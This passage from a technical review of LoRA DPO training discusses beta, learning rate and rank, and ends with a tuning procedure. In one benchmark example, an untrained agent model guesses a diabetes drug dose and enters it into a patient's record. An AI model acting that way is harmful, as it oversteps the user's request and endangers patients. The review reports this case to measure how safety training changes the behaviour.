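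The models worked as agents on ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which another language model simulates the tools. In one task, the user asks for a larger dose of a patient's diabetes drug without saying how large. Before training, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 mg and entered it in the medical record. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose. An evaluator model scores each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and separately for helpfulness.

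To build preference pairs, Plaut collected attempts from 27 language models and paired attempts at the same task whose scores differed by at least two points. For each seed, Plaut assigned half the tasks to training and half to testing. One evaluator labelled the training pairs and a different one scored the trained policy, so learning the first evaluator's quirks did not raise the policy's score. Between two stages of training, Plaut merged the first adapter into the model and started a new one, so the model from the first stage became the reference for the second.

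The table averages the published rank-16 scores over the four models and both evaluators.

| Training | Safety, beta 0.1 | Safety, beta 0.05 | Helpfulness, beta 0.1 | Helpfulness, beta 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 1.35 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| Safety | 2.18 | 2.39 | 1.69 | 1.48 |
| Helpfulness | 1.46 | 1.48 | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.05 | 2.24 | 1.83 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.12 | 2.13 | 1.70 | 1.58 |
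| Both at once | 1.97 | 2.13 | 1.71 | 1.67 |

Safety training raised the safety score by 0.83 points at a beta of 0.1 and by 1.05 points at a beta of 0.05. The lower beta gave the higher safety score in seven of the eight combinations of model and evaluator. But when safety training came after helpfulness training, the two betas gave almost the same safety score.

The larger gain at the lower beta fits the prediction that pairs keep their influence for longer when beta is low. The learning rate was ten times what Hugging Face recommends for LoRA DPO, so the gaps had probably grown wide enough for beta to matter. Long responses would widen them further, because changes in log-probability add up over tokens, and an attempt can be up to 8,000 tokens long. The theory also predicts that beta matters little in short runs or at low learning rates, but testing this would require a lower learning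 rate, which the study didn't include.

Lowering beta seems to have moved the policies further along the same trade-off between safety and helpfulness, without improving it. At a beta of 0.1, safety training reduced helpfulness by 0.64 points for each point of safety gained. At 0.05, it reduced helpfulness by 0.70 points. Across all the training configurations, Plaut found that changes in safety and helpfulness fell roughly on one downward line ($R^2 = 0.77$). The better safety scores at a beta of 0.05 may therefore reflect only more drift.

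Plaut measured persistence as the share of the safety gain left after helpfulness training, with the model trained only on helpfulness as the zero point. At rank 16, persistence was 84% at betas of both 0.05 and 0.1. Safety training produced a larger gain at the lower beta, but helpfulness training also removed more of it, 0.15 points compared with 0.13.

One reason to be cautious about the 84% is that helpfulness training on its own left the average helpfulness score where it started, at about 2.2. Plaut acknowledges that the helpfulness training may have been ineffective in general, but is sceptical of this explanation. The training did recover about 0.14 points of helpfulness after safety training. Even so, a second stage that didn't raise helpfulness on its own is a weak test of whether earlier training persists.

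Raising the rank from 16 to 64 made little difference. At rank 64, persistence averaged 80% at a beta of 0.05 and 92% at 0.1, and both confidence intervals overlap those for rank 16. The downward line between safety and helpfulness was also nearly the same, with an $R^2$ of 0.75. Alpha stayed at 32, so the multiplier $\alpha/r$ fell from 2 to 0.5. According to the theory, this is the right way to compare ranks at a single learning rate, because the best rate should then stay about the same.

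Plaut also suggests that rank 64 approximates full-parameter training fairly well, citing Thinking Machines. That evidence comes from supervised training and reinforcement learning, and Plaut didn't have enough memory to run full-parameter DPO as a check. The experiment therefore shows that rank 16 was enough to learn this behaviour about as well as rank 64, but not that either rank matches full-parameter DPO.

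### Rank sweeps in DPO and supervised training

Hounie, Kanatsoulis and colleagues (2024), in *LoRTA*, also varied rank under DPO, but with an adapter of their own design. Ordinary LoRA gives every weight matrix its own $A$ and $B$. LoRTA treats the changes to all the attention matrices as a single five-dimensional array and shares its factors across layers, attention heads and matrix types. On Llama 2 7B, a rank-1 LoRTA adapter has about 4,000 weights, compared with 524,000 for a rank-1 LoRA adapter.

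At a beta of 0.1, LoRTA and LoRA performed about equally well at rank 1. LoRTA reached a held-out DPO loss of 0.43 and an MT-Bench score of 4.14, compared with 0.44 and 4.08 for LoRA. Raising LoRTA's rank did not steadily lower its loss, which was higher than LoRA's at rank 2, but in supervised instruction tuning the loss fell steadily as the adapters grew.

The uneven result with LoRTA is not evidence that a higher rank hurts ordinary LoRA. DPO may need less capacity than supervised training, but the learning rate may also have contributed. Hounie and colleagues swept it for the supervised runs but left it at $5\times10^{-5}$ for DPO, and they suggest that more tuning might smooth out the results. The rules for scaling the learning rate with rank also assume a product of two matrices, while LoRTA multiplies five factors.

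Both rank-1 losses are well below the starting value of 0.693, so even a tiny adapter learned something that held for new pairs. At the 2 bits per weight used in the earlier capacity estimate, its 4,000 weights would store about 8,000 bits, so it must have relied on a pattern common to many pairs, such as a difference in style. The pairs may also have been easy to tell apart, in which case harder preferences could still need a higher rank.

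Lee and colleagues found a steadier benefit from raising the rank, but in supervised training. They tuned the learning rate separately at ranks from 4 to 256 on a 1-billion-parameter model, and the best score rose with rank for plain LoRA and four variants of it. At any given rank, the five methods scored within 1.7 points of each other on mathematics and 2.2 on code.

The small differences that remained sometimes reversed with rank, so an experiment at a single rank could favour either method. PiSSA, a variant that starts its adapter from the strongest directions of the pretrained matrix, trailed plain LoRA by up to 1.67 points on mathematics at ranks of 32 and below, but led by 0.33 points at rank 256. PiSSA also needed a learning rate about ten times lower. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the loss curving about ten times as sharply at PiSSA's starting point, which means smaller steps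 can overshoot.

The learning rate mattered far more than the choice of LoRA variant. The table shows part of the sweep for plain LoRA at rank 128, with scores on mathematics problems given as percentages.

| Batch size | $2\times10^{-5}$ | $2\times10^{-4}$ | $6.3\times10^{-4}$ | $1.1\times10^{-3}$ | $2\times10^{-3}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11.2 | 20.0 | 18.0 | 11.7 | 1.5 |
| 64 | 9.1 | 17.5 | 20.5 | 19.8 | 13.3 |
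| 128 | 7.0 | 15.9 | 19.6 | 20.3 | 17.0 |

Every batch size reached about 20%, but at a different learning rate. A batch eight times as large needed a learning rate about 5.6 times as high. A lab that tuned the learning rate at a batch size of 16 and kept it at 128 would lose 4 points, twice the largest gap between variants.

These rates are too high for DPO. The general pattern probably applies to DPO too, since it doesn't depend on the supervised loss, but the width of the curve may differ.

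### Beta sweeps that trained every weight

Plaut's two betas differ by only a factor of two. Among the experiments covered so far, the wider beta sweeps used full-parameter training. In the Tülu 3 sweep, a shorter run or a lower learning rate helped more than any increase in beta, which is a good reason to choose the learning rate and run length before searching over beta.

The Alignment Handbook's move to a beta of 0.01 is harder to use as evidence because the number of epochs also changed. We also can't tell from benchmark scores alone whether a higher beta gave a better policy or just one that stayed closer to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues addressed this in the original DPO experiments by plotting reward against KL, though they also used full-parameter training. The same plot for adapter training would test the theory much more directly than Plaut's safety scores.

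### Settings in recent LoRA DPO papers

Many papers use LoRA DPO as a tool without studying its settings. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained a small classifier on up to 500 labelled pairs, used it to label as many as 50,000 more, and ran DPO on those. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train a strong model on preference labels from weaker ones. The table lists their settings alongside those of four other studies.

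| Study | Model size | Rank | Beta | Learning rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | 7B | 8 | searched 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 | searched $10^{-6}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$ | 2 epochs |
| Ferrara and colleagues | 0.5B to 8B | 32 | 0.1 | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 1,000 steps |
| Oi and colleagues | 8B | 16 | 1 | $2\times10^{-5}$ and $4\times10^{-5}$ | 3 epochs |
| Hounie and colleagues | 7B | 1 (LoRA) | 0.1 | $5\times10^{-5}$ | 1 epoch |
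| Plaut | 7B to 14B | 16 and 64 | 0.05 and 0.1 | $5\times10^{-5}$ | 1 epoch (3 for joint training) |
| Galatolo and Beloucif | 0.6B to 14B | 16 | 0.1 | $10^{-4}$ | 1 epoch |

Five of the six studies used or tried a beta of 0.1. The learning rates vary much more. Excluding the search by Jeon and colleagues, they range from $5\times10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$, a factor of 20.

The learning rate summed over all steps gives a rough limit on how far each run could move its adapter's weights. The sum is about 0.005 for Ferrara and colleagues. Galatolo and Beloucif trained on 50,000 pairs at a batch size of 64, which gives about 780 steps and a sum of 0.08, 16 times as much. Warm-up and decay would lower both figures. Two runs described as "LoRA DPO, beta 0.1" can therefore move their policies by very different amounts.

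The high learning rates aren't clearly too high. Galatolo and Beloucif used held-out data to choose $10^{-4}$ from a range of $5\times10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-4}$. The lowest rate in that range is ten times the rate Hugging Face recommends, so they didn't test whether the recommended rate would have done better.

They also used the same learning rate and beta for DPO and IPO, and found that label errors hurt DPO more. This may be because, in theory, IPO aims for a finite gap on a wrongly labelled pair and DPO doesn't. A high learning rate would make this difference larger, so label errors might have hurt DPO less if it had been tuned separately.

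### What a baseline with a low learning rate can show

A LoRA baseline trained for one epoch at $5\times10^{-7}$, the full-parameter rate from the Zephyr recipe, would stay close to the SFT model if it used 1,000 pairs and a batch size of 32. The epoch would take about 31 steps, and the learning rates over those steps would sum to 0.000016. That is about 300 times less than in the runs by Ferrara and colleagues, which still stopped well short of the ideal DPO solution.

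A new method that beats such a baseline has beaten roughly the SFT model, which is little evidence about DPO. The baseline can't show that LoRA lacks capacity, since the run never came near using it. Nor can it show that beta doesn't matter, because every pair's weight would still be close to one half. Good scores on MMLU or GSM8K wouldn't show that DPO avoids forgetting, because the policy has barely moved from the SFT model.

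A single benchmark can fail to reveal the problem. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with rank-16 adapters on the attention layers. DPO changed their MT-Bench scores by −0.14, +0.12 and +0.04. These changes are all smaller than the 0.32 difference between two tests of the same Zephyr model, so a reader who saw only these scores might suspect that DPO had no effect.

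The adapters in this study were strong enough to alter a model's answers, even though DPO produced only small changes. ORPO, another preference method, cut one model's MT-Bench score from 6.33 to 2.12 using adapters of the same rank and placement. DPO also had some effect inside the models. After DPO, a simple classifier reading the internal activations of two of the three models was worse at telling chosen responses from rejected ones.

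*Towards Spec Learning* (Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka, 2026) compared DPO with a method that trains no weights. Language models turned 20 preference pairs into a written prompt, while DPO trained on about 1,000 pairs. The prompt won about 70% of comparisons on average across seven datasets. A win rate doesn't measure how far DPO moved the policy, so the result could reflect good prompts, a weak DPO baseline or both.

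Krishnan and colleagues report that DPO learned a real signal from Anthropic's helpfulness data, where it scored 0.70 and the prompt scored 0.55, with 0.50 as chance. The head-to-head result on that dataset also depended on the judge: a prompt written with the same settings won 29% of comparisons under one judge and 58% under another. Reporting the DPO baseline's KL and log-ratio gap would at least show whether it had trained properly, regardless of the judge.

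### A tuning procedure

The procedure below compares LoRA with full-parameter DPO on a model of about 8 billion parameters. Some steps follow from the mathematics and others from experiments, which often used a different kind of training.

| Step | Support from derivation | Support from experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the reference | The starting loss must be $\ln 2$ | Not needed |
| Sweep the learning rate first | Beta has little effect until gaps widen | Tülu 3's full-parameter DPO sweep |
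| Try LoRA rates around ten times higher | Rough estimate only | One matched DPO comparison at 0.5B, plus supervised training and reinforcement learning |
| Then sweep beta | A lower beta keeps pairs influential for longer | Plaut's two betas, at one learning rate |
| Then vary rank with alpha fixed | The best learning rate should barely change | Supervised sweeps; Plaut's two ranks are consistent |
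| Compare at equal KL | KL is the cost in the DPO objective | Rafailov and colleagues' full-parameter runs |

Every run should use the same merged, 16-bit SFT model as its starting point and reference, with the same pairs, batch size and number of steps. The checks described earlier, on the starting loss, the logged rewards and a few sample responses, apply to each run.

The **learning-rate sweep** keeps beta at 0.1. The LoRA runs use a rank-32 adapter on all the attention and feed-forward matrices, with learning rates of $10^{-6}$, $3\times10^{-6}$, $10^{-5}$, $3\times10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$. The full-parameter DPO runs use a tenth of each rate, with 32-bit master weights. If the best result is at either end of the range, the sweep needs a wider range. The LoRA range covers every fixed rate in the table of published settings.

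Win rate and KL on held-out prompts are better than held-out loss for choosing between runs, because held-out loss predicted chat quality poorly for Zephyr. When two learning rates look equally good, the lower one is safer. In the supervised sweep by Lee and colleagues at a batch size of 64, a learning rate about a third of the best one lowered the score by 3 points, while one three times the best lowered it by 7.

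It helps to check the reward margins from the best run before sweeping beta. If they are mostly below 0.2, a lower beta would change very little, and a longer run or a higher learning rate would be a better use of time.

Otherwise, the betas to try are 0.01, 0.03 and 0.3, each at the best learning rate and at one neighbouring rate. The neighbouring rate should be the next one down for the two smaller betas, since the policy will tend to move further from the reference model, and the next one up for 0.3.

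Validation loss, which Jeon and colleagues used to select their hyperparameters, is a poor basis for choosing beta. If a policy has a gap of 10 nats on 80% of held-out pairs and −10 nats on the rest, its loss is 0.51 at a beta of 0.1, 0.53 at 0.2 and 1.01 at 0.5, although the policy is the same. The loss partly measures how well beta converts gaps into probabilities, so a worse policy can have a lower loss if its beta happens to be better matched.

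The rank experiment repeats the best LoRA run at ranks 8 and 128, with alpha and the learning rate unchanged. If the training code raises alpha in proportion to the rank, the learning rate should in theory be halved for every fourfold increase in rank. Results that keep improving up to rank 128 would suggest that capacity was a limit. If all three ranks do equally well, any remaining gap to full-parameter DPO probably has another cause.

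This plan requires 13 LoRA runs and 11 full-parameter runs. If each LoRA run takes 20 GPU-hours, as Plaut's runs did, the LoRA runs would take about 260 GPU-hours in total. Ordinary chat data should take less time, because long agent tasks slowed Plaut's runs. The best setting for each method then needs runs with at least three seeds, since the best result in a sweep tends to be partly luck.

Plotting win rate against KL for several checkpoints from each final run makes it possible to compare the runs at equal KL. Each checkpoint generates answers to the same 500 held-out prompts, and these answers are used to estimate its KL from the 16-bit SFT model. If the difference in log-probability between the two models has a standard deviation of 15 nats across answers, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.7 nats. A judge then compares the answers with the SFT model's to give the win rate.

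Suppose full-parameter DPO has a win rate of 60% at a KL of 10 nats and 66% at its final KL of 20, while LoRA finishes at 62% with a KL of 14. LoRA's final model is 4 points behind the full-parameter one. But linear interpolation between the two full-parameter checkpoints gives 62.4% at a KL of 14, so LoRA trails by only 0.4 points at the same KL. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so a 0.4-point difference could easily be noise.

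The next experiment would be a LoRA run with more steps or a slightly higher learning rate. If it reached a 66% win rate at a KL of about 20, the original 4-point gap came from stopping early. If its win rate were clearly lower at the same KL, across seeds and under a second judge, LoRA would be learning the preferences less efficiently. Answer length also needs checking at this point.

Two policies with the same KL can also have changed in different ways. A win rate in English would not reveal side effects such as Tülu 2's multilingual losses and Tülu 3's small declines in safety. Capability and safety tests are therefore worth running on the checkpoints matched for KL as well as the final models.
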